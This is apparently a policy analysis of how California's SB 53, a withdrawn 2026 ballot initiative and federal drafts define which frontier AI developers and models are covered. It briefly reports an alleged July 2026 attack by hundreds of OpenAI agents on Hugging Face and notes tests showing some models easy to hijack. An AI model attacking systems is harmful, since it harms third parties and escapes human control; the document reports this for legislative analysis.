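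John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) that lawmakers should begin by requiring transparency, because AI changes too quickly for prescriptive rules to keep up. This is a good argument for light duties but a less persuasive defense of a fixed definition, since the 10^26 threshold is itself a prescriptive rule and a developer below it has no duty of transparency.

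The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed in October 2025 that SB 53's compute threshold would not capture the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models. Yet tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, indicated that these models were far more vulnerable to hijacking than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The example shows that compute does not measure how well a developer has secured a model. It does not prove that the law should cover DeepSeek's models, because a model that is easy to hijack is not necessarily capable of causing a catastrophe.

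In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue for leaving revision to legislators as evidence accumulates. They describe a dilemma in which lawmakers who act early may entrench ineffective policies, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence that can inform later laws. They also treat which companies to cover as one of the early choices that will shape California's approach for years.

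This reasoning is convincing for most of the law, but it has a gap when applied to the threshold. SB 53 requires incident reports only about frontier models. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the law merely encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving smaller models. A company that has never trained a frontier model has no reporting duty. The state will therefore learn much less about models below 10^26 operations than about those above. If the threshold is too high, the evidence for lowering it will have to come largely from elsewhere, such as academic research, CAISI or the news.

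The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI consult companies, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities, and update it regularly. It argues that a compute threshold can cover too many models and also miss capable ones. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10^26 operations, and the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. These projections depend on estimates, because developers seldom publish their compute. Developers can also shrink a large model through distillation, quantization (storing its parameters less precisely) or pruning (deleting some of them), and keep much of its ability.

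CAISI has more relevant expertise than a state technology department, but a capability definition would still need tests that developers can apply in time to know their duties, and the Center does not propose any. There is also little evidence that agencies would revise thresholds faster than legislatures. Commerce never finished its rule under Executive Order 14110, and the European Commission had not changed the EU's threshold by September 2026. These cases show that an agency with the power to update a threshold may not use it, which is a reason to add deadlines.

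### The federal drafts of 2026

Two related proposals in Congress would create a federal definition. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), its compute threshold matches California's, and its heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. The draft would also give CAISI a permanent statutory basis and a director to oversee evaluations of AI systems, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

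The second proposal, the FRONTIER Act, came out of the same project. Its sponsors introduced it on July 23, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also uses 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it divides developers differently. A large frontier developer is one that had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. For a very large one, the thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. Very large developers would also have to undergo assessments by licensed independent organizations.

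The spending test covers some of the well-funded startups that SB 53 misses. A company with $60 million in sales and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would be large under the FRONTIER Act but not under SB 53. An established company with $10 billion in yearly revenue could train one frontier model for a few hundred million dollars and be large only under SB 53.

#### A threshold that can only rise

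The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise, but not lower, the compute threshold or the dollar amounts by regulation, after public notice and comment. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years, decide whether an increase was warranted, and publish the reasons. A new threshold would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

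The Under Secretary would have to set each threshold at the level best calculated to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware, development costs and inflation. If the Under Secretary found that better algorithms had made models below 10^26 operations dangerous, these criteria would point to a lower threshold, but the Act would give the Under Secretary no authority to set one, so only Congress could. An Under Secretary who had raised the threshold to 10^27 could perhaps lower it to 5 × 10^26, because that is still above the figure in the statute, though a developer could contest that reading.

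The one-way power would calm fears of regulatory overreach, but the agency could only narrow a definition that covered too much, not widen one that covered too little. The bill's emergency powers have the same limit. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, but could not start with a smaller model. By default, the order would also cover later models trained substantially on the suspended model's outputs, so a distilled model could be covered without meeting the definition of a frontier model.

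#### What preemption would do to a state threshold

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Section 121 of the Great American AI Act draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The section would leave in place generally applicable laws and rules on the deployment or use of AI, as eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* notes. A state might argue that parts of SB 53 survive because they apply when a developer deploys a model, but a document from Trahan's office suggests otherwise. It describes the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal standards. Roll Call reports that Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turns a floor for state legislation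 into a federal ceiling.

*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says the second bill would instead bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI. The document does not mention the three-year limit. BillTrack50 summarizes the affected subjects as risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and says states would keep their authority over consumer protection and the protection of minors.

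The effect on SB 53 would depend largely on what "new" means. If it means obligations that a state adopts after the federal law, SB 53 might survive in its present form. But lowering its threshold to 3 × 10^25 would impose duties on developers who had none before, and they could argue that federal law forbids it. If they won, California would still have to review its definition every year but could not extend it. If "new" means anything beyond the federal requirements, much of the existing SB 53 could also be preempted.

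A federal definition would also influence California even if it did not preempt state law. Under Section 22757.14, the Department of Technology must align its recommendations with a definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Commerce raised the federal threshold to 10^27, the department would have to recommend adopting it or explain why that would defeat those purposes.

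Neither proposal is law. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported in December that nobody had formally introduced the Great American AI Act, and the FRONTIER Act was still in committee at its last recorded action. A new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to introduce it again. Meanwhile, California's legislators introduced several AI bills, including AB 1 and SB 27, on the first day of their new session.

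## Early 2026: a proposed commission that would define the threshold

Initiative 25-0034 would have moved the definition from California's Legislature to a new state commission, which would have set it by regulation and reviewed it at least once a year. The proponent amended the text four days after SB 53 took effect and withdrew it the following month, so Californians never voted on it. But the initiative goes into far more detail than SB 1047 or SB 53 about how a regulator could turn capability into a legal test.

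### Filing and withdrawal

Alexander Oldham, who had no experience of political campaigns, filed the measure on December 1, 2025. That version would have let the commission license AI companies, according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025). The amended text, Oldham's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026), replaced licensing with an optional yearly certificate. Certified companies would have had to give 14 days' notice before a "capability expansion", meaning a change that materially increased the risk from their systems, while uncertified companies would have had to give 45 days' notice.

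CalMatters reported in January that one proposed measure would let a commission slow or stop AI development if its members suspected a catastrophic risk. Under the amended text, however, the commission could issue an emergency order only with substantial evidence of a clear and present danger. Otherwise it could delay only uncertified companies, for up to 180 days, and only if a certified competitor had shown that better protections were feasible.

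The Legislative Analyst's Office, the state's fiscal adviser, expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, generally covered by fees and penalties on the regulated companies (*A.G. File No. 2025-034*, 2026). It could not say how many companies would be regulated, or whether some would change their research and investment in California in response. This funding gave the commission a reason to define the threshold broadly, because companies left out would have paid nothing. That incentive was probably weak, though, because a handful of large developers might have covered the whole budget. A company with $4 billion in California revenue could have owed the maximum assessment of $20 million a year.

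Oldham could start collecting signatures on February 4, 2026, and needed 546,651 of them by August 3, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026). Collecting them would have cost about $8.2 million at the 2024 average of $15.08 per required signature reported by Ballotpedia. To reach the November 2026 ballot, he would have had to submit them sooner, because the state had to finish verifying signatures by June 25 and recommended submitting them by mid-April at the latest.

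Meanwhile OpenAI asked the state's Fair Political Practices Commission to investigate Oldham's connections, according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026), which draws largely on a Politico interview. Oldham's stepsister is a senior employee of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. He called this a coincidence and said they had not been close for 20 years. Anthropic said it had no part in the measure and opposed it. Oldham told Politico that he withdrew "due to threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI", and also that he had never intended a serious campaign. Hackeling's *Withdrawal of 2011, Related to Artificial Intelligence Worker Protection* (2026), the Secretary of State's February 26 notice to county officials, gives no reason for the withdrawal. Oldham withdrew a companion measure on nonprofit and public benefit AI companies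 at the same time (Hackeling, *Withdrawal of 2010, Related to Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

None of this is evidence for or against the design. But Oldham said he wrote the text without lawyers and asked chatbots about legal details. The text has some unresolved details that an experienced drafter might have caught.

### Which companies the measure would have covered

The duties would have applied to a "frontier AI company", defined by its location, scale and capability. To meet the location requirement, a company had to have either its main frontier research site in California or at least 100 people in the state whose primary work was frontier AI. A foreign developer with no California staff would have been outside the law no matter how many Californians used its models. A company based in Seattle could perhaps have stayed out by keeping its California frontier AI team at 99 people.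 An anti-evasion clause covered restructuring and other transactions, but arguably not a decision not to hire.

For scale, the company had to meet at least two of six criteria:

- a market valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of its value or operations;
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development;
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development;
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI-enabled products or services;
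- a system trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or with more than an adjusted figure set by the commission;
- more than 500 employees worldwide working on AI.

These criteria would have covered the startup with billions of dollars from investors and few customers, which SB 53 treats lightly. Bommasani and colleagues warn that thresholds based on a company's properties can also cover huge firms from other industries that are only exploring AI. A bank might well have met the revenue and staffing criteria, but the measure would have covered it only if it also had a sufficiently capable system.

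*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for regulating companies instead of models. It contends that model thresholds written before reasoning models appeared would have missed them, although they were plainly at the frontier. Oldham's text required both a large company and a capable system, so it could have missed a dangerous model if either condition was not met. Suppose a company of 60 people in Oakland raised $400 million and cheaply built a model that could help design a pathogen. The company would have been too small for the text to cover, whatever the capability threshold. The commission could have lowered the compute figure among the scale criteria, but the company would still have met only one of the two criteria it needed.

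The capability requirement was that the company "develops or maintains Exclusive Operational Control over" a system meeting the Frontier Capability Threshold. The text defines such control as control over the weights, training, modification and deployment settings, and the ability to shut the system down. If a cloud provider held a copy of the weights, configured it for its own customers and could switch it off, the developer might have argued that its control was not exclusive. It is also unclear whether a company would have qualified if it had developed a system but no longer controlled it. The California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), the official summary for petitions, refers to companies that "develop or control" advanced systems, which suggests that either developing or controlling one would have been enough.

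A company unsure of its status could have asked the commission for a determination, and the commission would have published an annual list of frontier AI companies.

### Openly released weights

The measure did not cover systems whose developer had publicly released the weights under a license permitting unrestricted use, modification and redistribution. A license that barred military use would not have qualified. The exclusion fits the idea of exclusive control, because a developer cannot shut down copies that others have downloaded.

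Under the proposal, a decision to release a model's weights would have counted as a capability expansion, which required an assessment first. The check would have come at the last moment when it could still prevent harm. Its strength would have depended on whether the commission required its own approval for high-risk expansions or only ordinary notice.

A new company might have avoided even the assessment. It would have had at least 60 days to register after meeting the definition, and the rules on expansion applied only to expansions "occurring after registration". A company that finished its first sufficiently capable model on March 1 and published the weights on March 20 could have argued that no assessment was due because it had not yet registered. The commission could have answered that the definition of a covered system requires an assessment before any release. The two clauses conflict,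 and a court would have had to choose between them.

### The commission and its instructions

The California AI Safety Commission would have had seven members. The Governor would have appointed three, subject to confirmation by the state Senate, and the Attorney General two. The Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly would have appointed one each. Members would have served staggered six-year terms and could have been removed only for cause. They would have needed expertise in AI, its economics, corporate governance or a related field. The measure would have barred anyone who had held a senior role at a frontier AI company in the previous three years, or had earned more than $100,000 from such companies in any of those years. Such rules protect independence but exclude many of the people who know the newest systems best. The measure partly made up for this by allowing higher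 salaries for specialist staff and creating a technical advisory committee.

The commission's main task was to find the level of capability at which AI systems "pose material risk of externalized harms", meaning harms that fall on workers or the public instead of the developer. The measure listed five categories: job displacement at a scale that affects California employment; safety risks such as physical harm, damage to infrastructure and biosecurity threats; loss of human control over consequential decisions; threats to democratic integrity; and dangerous concentration of power. The measure joined the categories with "or", so a material risk in any one of them would have been enough.

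Before adopting a definition, the commission had to consider six factors and make written findings on each. The second column below gives examples of what it might have used.

| Required factor | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Ability to replace human cognitive work across professions | Licensing examinations, standardized professional tasks |
| Ability to work alone for long periods, adapt and carry out plans | Length of tasks completed without help |
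| Training compute, inference compute (used when the model answers) and other technical measures | Comparison of compute with test scores |
| Demonstrated real-world effects | Employment data, incident reports, court findings |
| Projected effects | Forecasts of capability and use |
| Input from the technical committee, industry, labor organizations and the public | Advice, hearings and written comments |

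A commission created by the November 2026 election would have had recent material on the fourth factor when it began work. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The alleged attack bears on both safety and loss of control, but the commission would have needed more than allegations to support a finding.

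It could then have written the definition using any combination of scores on tests or professional examinations; technical figures such as compute or the number of parameters; descriptions of abilities with objective indicators; measures of autonomous operation; and other measurable criteria tied to the factors. Unlike SB 1047's agency, which could have changed only the compute figures, the commission could have dropped compute altogether. It could also have relied on compute alone if its findings explained why that identified risky systems. Koessler and colleagues would have advised against relying on compute alone, because they would use it only as a first filter.

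Finally, the commission had to publish its methods, benchmarks and threshold values, and to document and publish each test before applying it to any company. Publication lets developers prepare and outsiders check the results. But published test questions can end up in training data, so a model may score well because it was trained on the answers. A detailed test of knowledge about pathogens could itself be dangerous to publish. The commission might have released the method and sample questions and kept the rest secret, but that reading is risky because the tests "shall be published".

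### A worked definition

Suppose that after public comment the commission had adopted this definition, whose numbers are invented:

*An AI system meets the Frontier Capability Threshold if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it, including all later training, and if, under the published test conditions, it either (a) completes without human help at least half of 200 professional tasks that each take a skilled person about 16 hours, or (b) takes control of at least 5 of 20 simulated company networks without human help.*

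Part (a) roughly requires a time horizon of 16 hours, meaning that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled human 16 hours.

The measure did not expressly require companies to test a model before they knew whether they were covered. The compute floor would have let developers of small models calculate that they were not covered, and the rest would have known that they needed to test. To justify the floor, the commission would have had to find that models below 10^25 FLOP rarely pass either test. If it had tested 60 models and 14 had passed, all trained with more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the floor would have been reasonable and left some margin for algorithms that need less compute. If 3 of the 14 had been below the floor, it would have been hard to defend.

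Part (a) would have required findings on professional work and on autonomy, and a further finding linking them to jobs in California. That link is the weakest part of the definition. A model that fails half of its two-day tasks may still need a person to check everything it does, so employers might replace few people. To justify setting the threshold at half, the commission would have had to show which occupations consist largely of such tasks and what employers did once models reached that level.

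For part (b), the commission would have had to find that the simulated networks resembled real, defended ones and that models able to take them over could cause serious harm outside the test. It would also have had to explain in its findings why the definition contains no biology test, and to discuss democracy and concentration of power, which the fourth factor names but neither test measures.

Now take two invented companies, Alder and Birch. Each has one leading model, and neither has released its weights.

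| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI staff in California | 220 | 400 |
| AI staff worldwide | 350 | 450 |
| Valuation | $8 billion | $12 billion, mostly AI |
| Capital raised for AI | $3 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Yearly AI research spending | $900 million | $700 million |
| Yearly AI revenue | $40 million | $150 million |
| Training compute | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Professional tasks completed | 118 of 200 | 62 of 200 |
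| Networks taken over | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| **Covered?** | **Yes** | **No** |

Alder meets two scale criteria, capital and research spending. Its model is above the compute floor and completes 59 percent of the professional tasks, which is enough even though it fails the network test. Birch meets four scale criteria, but its model passes neither test.

SB 53 would treat them the other way round. Birch is a frontier developer under that law, though not a large one, because its model exceeds 10^26 operations, and Alder has no duties. If the tests are sound, the worked definition better identifies which model needs attention. But if Alder had reached the same scores with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the definition's compute floor would have excluded it as well. The commission could have removed the floor, but many more companies would then have had to test their models.

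Alder's result is also fairly secure. With 200 tasks, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so Alder's true success rate probably lies between 52 and 66 percent. A model that completed 104 tasks would have scored 52 percent, with a range from about 45 to 59, and could easily have scored below half on a second set of equally hard tasks. The published method would have had to specify whether the measured score or the whole range had to exceed half.

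### One threshold for five kinds of harm

Job displacement and biosecurity are a poor fit for the same threshold. Biosecurity risk depends on the most a model can do, because one user with a sufficiently capable model could start an epidemic. Job displacement depends much more on a model's price and on how many employers adopt it. A cheap, mediocre model that answers customer calls at thousands of companies could eliminate more jobs than the most capable model.

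Measuring use directly would be a better way to address job displacement. Bommasani and colleagues find thresholds based on a model's impact promising but see practical problems, including that developers may not know how people use their models, especially open ones. Oldham's text addressed part of this difficulty at a later stage by requiring the commission to find substantial evidence of identifiable displacement attributable to a company's systems, or to substantially similar ones, before making that company compensate for lost jobs. A company wrongly covered on employment grounds might therefore have paid no compensation, but it would still have had to register, pay fees and give notice of expansions.

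The other categories raise different problems. Even fairly modest models can write convincing fake posts, so a threshold set where manipulation first becomes a material risk might include almost every language model. The scale criteria would then have determined who was covered. Concentration of power depends almost entirely on who owns an AI system, what competitors have and who relies on it, and I know of no test score that would measure those things.

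The commission could have avoided a single scale by writing alternative tests, one for each harm, as the worked definition does. This would also have been safer in court. The measure provided that if a court struck down one harm category, the others would survive. The tests for the surviving categories could still be used, whereas a single score combining all five harms would probably have to be rewritten.

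However, every covered company would have needed a plan that addressed all five categories, whichever test its model had passed. Alder, covered for its accounting and engineering skills, would still have had to plan for biosecurity and election manipulation. The measure did require any mitigation to be connected to, and roughly proportional to, harm that the company's systems caused, so some parts of the plan could have been short. A cleaner design would attach duties to each test, so that a company whose model passed only the employment test would have only employment duties.

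### Letting the Legislature widen coverage but not narrow it

Under the *California Constitution*, the Legislature can change a law that voters enacted by initiative only with the voters' approval, unless the initiative permits otherwise. Oldham's text allowed two-thirds of each house to pass amendments that furthered its purposes. Micheli's *Vote requirements for the Legislature to amend voter-approved ballot measures* shows that two-thirds, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members, is the most common requirement. But amendments "narrowing coverage", weakening enforcement or reducing the commission's authority would have needed a public vote.

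California courts are strict about such limits even when they are less explicit. Voters passed Proposition 103 in 1988 to make insurers seek approval for their rates, and allowed the Legislature to amend it only to further its purposes. Two years later, both houses voted unanimously to exempt surety insurance, which guarantees that someone will meet an obligation. The state's Supreme Court struck down the exemption in *Amwest Surety Ins. Co. v. Wilson* (1995), an opinion by George. The court would have upheld the exemption if any reasonable construction showed that it furthered the voters' purposes, but found none. The insurer argued that with less to supervise, the commissioner could concentrate on the kinds of insurance voters cared about most. The court answered that voters had chosen to apply the law broadly. An appeals court later invalidated another amendment to the same law on similar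 grounds in *Foundation for Taxpayer etc. Rights v. Garamendi*.

A legislature that exempted some AI companies so that the commission could focus on the most dangerous ones would have faced the same objection, and under Oldham's text it would have had almost no answer. The rule has a sensible purpose, which is to protect a law passed by voters from being narrowed afterwards. Both SB 1047 and SB 53 were narrowed on their way through the Legislature, partly in response to opponents.

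Some mistakes would have been hard to correct. The commission could have narrowed its own threshold by regulation, subject to challenge in court, so correcting an overly broad capability test would not have required an election. But the statute would have fixed the dollar amounts and staffing figures without adjusting for inflation, and the commission could not have changed them. As the industry grew, $500 million in yearly research spending might have become ordinary for a mid-sized company, and raising the figure would have required a statewide vote. Lowering it would have required only the two-thirds majority, which is still more than an ordinary change to SB 53 requires.

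Some amendments would have been hard to classify. If the Legislature had raised the valuation criterion to $20 billion and lowered the research criterion to $200 million, some companies would have left the definition and others would have entered it. The text leaves unclear whether "narrowing" means reducing the total number of companies covered or removing any one company, and any resident could have sued to have a court decide.

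## What would apply before the commission had acted

Oldham wrote a temporary definition into section 2(b)(6) of the measure, to apply until the commission adopted its own. A system would have met this interim threshold if any one of the following was true:

- its training compute exceeded 10^26 FLOP;
- it achieved "passing scores sufficient for California licensure" in at least three of five fields: law (the California bar exam), medicine (all three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, or USMLE), accounting (the CPA exam), engineering (the PE exam) and financial analysis (the CFA exam);
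- it demonstrated a capacity to operate autonomously for more than 48 hours on complex multi-step tasks, without human intervention.

The model's developer would still have had to meet the requirements for location and scale. Of the two invented companies, Birch would have been covered on compute alone, because its mediocre model used 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Alder's better model used 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so Alder's status would have depended on the exam criterion or the 48-hour criterion.

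### The five exams

The leading models of 2025 and 2026 would probably have passed the exam test easily. In law, Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each missed between 13 and 23 of 200 multiple-choice bar questions, a score of about 88 to 94 percent. Descrybe sells a competing product, so any bias would likely run against these models. California's exam also includes five essays and a performance test, according to the State Bar of California's *State Bar Announces February 2026 Bar Exam Results*, but essays no longer seem to be much of an obstacle. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) describes an experiment in which law professors graded GPT-5.5's answers to their final exams on the same curve as their students' answers, and its grades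 ranged from B+ to A+.

In medicine, *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination* reports that ChatGPT scored 87, 85 and 80 percent on the exam's three steps, and DeepSeek scored 89, 93 and 84 percent. In finance, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six reasoning models on mock exams totaling 980 questions in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, and all six passed all three levels.

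Some older models would have passed too. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, also passed all three CFA levels in that study, and it scored 89 percent on USMLE questions in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. In 2025, engineers tested it on 76 PE practice questions about water and environmental engineering. With their best prompt, it answered about 74 percent correctly, which they considered a pass. GPT-4o would therefore have met the interim threshold on exams alone, with passes in three fields, although it was probably well below 10^26 operations, like other leading models of mid-2024.

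GPT-4, a year older, is harder to place. It failed the third CFA level. Naser, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI Chatbots Pass the Fundamentals of Engineering (FE)*, found that it answered 46 percent of 39 structural PE questions correctly and judged it unlikely to pass. It would therefore have needed law, medicine and accounting. It cleared a 60 percent pass mark in medicine, but the other two depend on method:

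- In accounting, NYSSCPA, New York's society of accountants, reported in 2023 that ChatGPT averaged 74.4 percent on a practice exam after seeing ten sample questions, just below the pass mark of 75. When researchers also had it work in steps, it averaged 84.3 percent.
- In law, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) recounts that early claims of parity with licensed lawyers looked weaker once researchers mapped the model's score more conservatively onto the official distribution. It then fell to around the 40th to 60th percentile of human test-takers.

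The measure did not specify a prompt, a grading method or the version of each exam. NYSSCPA's *CPA Exam Pass Rates Raise Questions* (2025) explains that the CPA exam has had a new structure since 2024, with three core sections and a discipline that the candidate chooses. The 2023 result is therefore for a version of the exam that is no longer used.

Much smaller models can pass one of the five exams. Gemma 2-27b, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, passed the 60 percent mark in medicine. By the usual formula, Google would have had to train it on more than 600 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, about 17 times as many as Qwen3-8B's developer used. Passing three is harder. GPT-3.5 barely passed in medicine and failed the first two CFA levels, and Financial Planning's *Which generative AI model did best on the CPA exam?* reports that a Llama model passed no section of the CPA exam. So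 the small models of 2024 would probably have failed the exam test, though newer ones that learned from stronger models might well pass.

This puts the threshold at roughly the level of the best models of spring 2024. By the end of 2026, nearly all of a large AI company's current general-purpose models would have met it, so coverage would have depended mostly on the location and scale requirements. Alder's model, with its strong results on professional tasks, would almost certainly have met the threshold.

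#### A licence that does not exist

The CFA Institute, a private association, awards the CFA charter, and California does not license people on the basis of its exam. On a literal reading, no CFA score is "sufficient for California licensure", so a model would have needed to pass three of the other four exams. GPT-4o would have had to add law or accounting to its passes in medicine and engineering. A court would probably have counted whatever score the Institute accepts, because the literal reading would make one of the five fields meaningless. Patel and colleagues took their pass marks from earlier studies, for example 70 percent overall and 60 percent in every topic at the first level, so a borderline model could pass by those marks and fail by the Institute's.

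#### Exams and jobs

The exams were presumably there because the measure was about lost jobs. But a person who passes the PE exam has usually also worked as an engineer for four years, and the exam does not test everything learned in that time. *PLE* (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 85 realistic engineering jobs. In one, the agent must check a cost estimate against drainage plans and write a memo with the corrected total. In another, it must route cables, pipes and sprinklers above 128 equipment cabinets without collisions. Frontier models score above 90 percent on popular knowledge benchmarks, but the best agent in this study, Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, averaged 50.6 percent.

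That is still a lot of engineering, and a score of 50 percent on hard assignments could affect employment. But the exam test would have treated this model and GPT-4o alike, even though they are more than two years apart. It would also have shown very little about the other harms in the measure, since a model can pass in accounting, engineering and finance even if it can't give useful information about pathogens.

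### Forty-eight hours of running time

The 48-hour test measures how long a system keeps going, which depends on its speed as well as its ability. Claude Opus 5.5 took an average of 63 minutes for each of those engineering jobs, far short of 48 hours. But if a user gave it 46 such jobs in a queue, it would run for just over 48 hours and cost about $790 at list prices. That run might meet the test, because the tasks are complex and have many steps, and nobody intervenes. The measure did not require the system to do the work well or to spend the 48 hours on a single task.

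The alleged attack on Hugging Face lasted around 60 hours, but California's complaint concerns hundreds of OpenAI's agents, and perhaps none of them individually ran for more than 48 hours. The attack meets the test if the "system" is the whole group, but more evidence is needed if it is a single agent.

Running time is different from a time horizon, such as the one the evaluator METR reports for many models, which counts the hours a skilled person would need for a task. If a model finishes in three hours what takes an engineer 60, that is evidence of a long time horizon, but the model has run for only three hours. Another model might spend 50 hours on work that takes a person five, and pass the 48-hour test. Running time also depends on hardware. A system that needs 60 hours for a project today would need 30 on chips twice as fast, and would no longer exceed 48 hours on that project even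 though it was just as capable.

The word "demonstrating" adds a difficulty, because a developer that had never let its model run for two days could say that it had demonstrated nothing. For the first six months, no commission would have existed to run a trial. Elsewhere in the measure, Oldham used a test that is simpler because a company knows what it has enabled. Under the interim rules on capability expansions, a covered company had to give notice before "enabling" more than 24 hours of operation without a human check-in or approval.

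### The calendar

If voters had approved the measure on November 3, 2026, its own terms would have produced these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 4, 2026 | The measure and its interim threshold take effect |
| February 2, 2027 | Deadline for companies already covered to register |
| May 3, 2027 | Deadline for the commission to become operational |
| September 30, 2027 | The interim threshold lapses, except for registered companies |

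The California Constitution would probably have delayed all of these dates by about six weeks. Under it, an initiative statute takes effect on the fifth day after the Secretary of State files the official statement of the vote, normally in mid-December, and a measure may postpone its own operation but not bring it forward. The intervals would have stayed the same, so the measure's own dates still show how they fit together.

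The 150-day limit ran from the day the commission became operational, so the interim threshold could have applied for 330 days in all. Oldham did not define "operational". Three of the seven commissioners needed Senate confirmation, and if that had delayed the start by two months, the interim threshold would have lapsed two months later. If the commission had started on time but written slowly, the threshold would not have been extended.

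Companies would have had to register three months before the commission was due to exist. The Attorney General would have received the registrations, but the measure gave only the commission the job of telling companies whether they were covered, so a company with doubts about its exam results would have had to decide for itself. Registering meant submitting an initial plan for all five categories of harm and paying a fee of $250,000 to $5 million, depending on revenue from California. The fee would have counted toward the first annual assessment. Birch would have paid $250,000 if less than $100 million of its revenue came from California. If the commission had then adopted the worked definition, Birch would no longer have been covered and might have had no assessment to set the fee against.

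### Fitting a rulemaking into 150 days

The measure required the commission to follow the California APA, so the commission would have had to complete the ordinary procedure between May 3 and September 30. It would first have had to hire staff, choose its tests, try them on enough models to know what they measured, write findings on the six required factors, and assess the economic effects of its proposal. If a California regulation will have an economic impact of more than $50 million in a year, the agency must send a fuller assessment to the state's Department of Finance at least 60 days before it publishes its notice. The definition's impact might well have exceeded that amount, because companies would have had compliance costs on top of the tens of millions of dollars a year that the California Legislative Analyst's Office expected the commission to cost.

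| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Department of Finance has the economic assessment (major regulations only) | At least 60 days |
| Public comment on the proposal | At least 45 days |
| Public comment on substantial changes | At least 15 days |
| Review by the Office of Administrative Law | Up to 30 working days, or about 42 days |

These periods add up to 162 days, which is more than 150 even without the time needed to draft the regulation and answer comments. If the regulation was not major, the total falls to 102 days and leaves 48 for everything else. The commissioners could have saved some time by drafting before May 3, and the Office sometimes finishes early. Still, a new agency with a contested technical question would have found it hard to finish in time.

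The effective date makes the schedule tighter. Regulations filed with the Secretary of State between June and August normally take effect on October 1, and those filed between September and November on January 1. For its definition to take effect on October 1, the commission would have needed to file by August 31. If the Office used all 30 working days, it would have had to receive the file by July 20. The two comment periods take 60 days, so the commission would have had to publish its proposal by May 21, within 18 days of opening. An agency can ask for an earlier effective date if it shows good cause, and an imminent lapse would have been a good reason.

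The Office of Administrative Law could also have rejected the definition. It checks every regulation against six standards. A statute must authorize the agency to adopt the regulation (*authority*), and the agency must cite the law that the regulation implements (*reference*). The regulation must not conflict with other law (*consistency*) or simply repeat another statute or regulation (*nonduplication*), and the people it affects must be able to understand it easily (*clarity*). The record must show that the regulation is needed (*necessity*).

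The initiative would have satisfied the authority and reference requirements. Necessity and clarity would have been harder to show, because the commission would have had to support each number with evidence and describe its tests clearly enough for a developer to apply them. After a rejection, an agency has 120 days to correct and resubmit the regulation. A single rejection in September would have made the commission miss the deadline.

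Suppose instead that the commission had worked at a more ordinary pace, spending four months on drafting and testing and sending its economic assessment to the Department of Finance on September 1. It could have published the proposal in mid-November, taken comments until the end of December, and put a revised text out for comment in February. If it had sent the file to the Office in mid-March 2028, approval might have come in late April, and the definition would normally have taken effect on July 1. That is 14 months after the commission opened and nine months after the interim threshold lapsed. No general threshold would have applied during those nine months unless the commission could have filled the gap with an emergency rule.

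### Companies left outside

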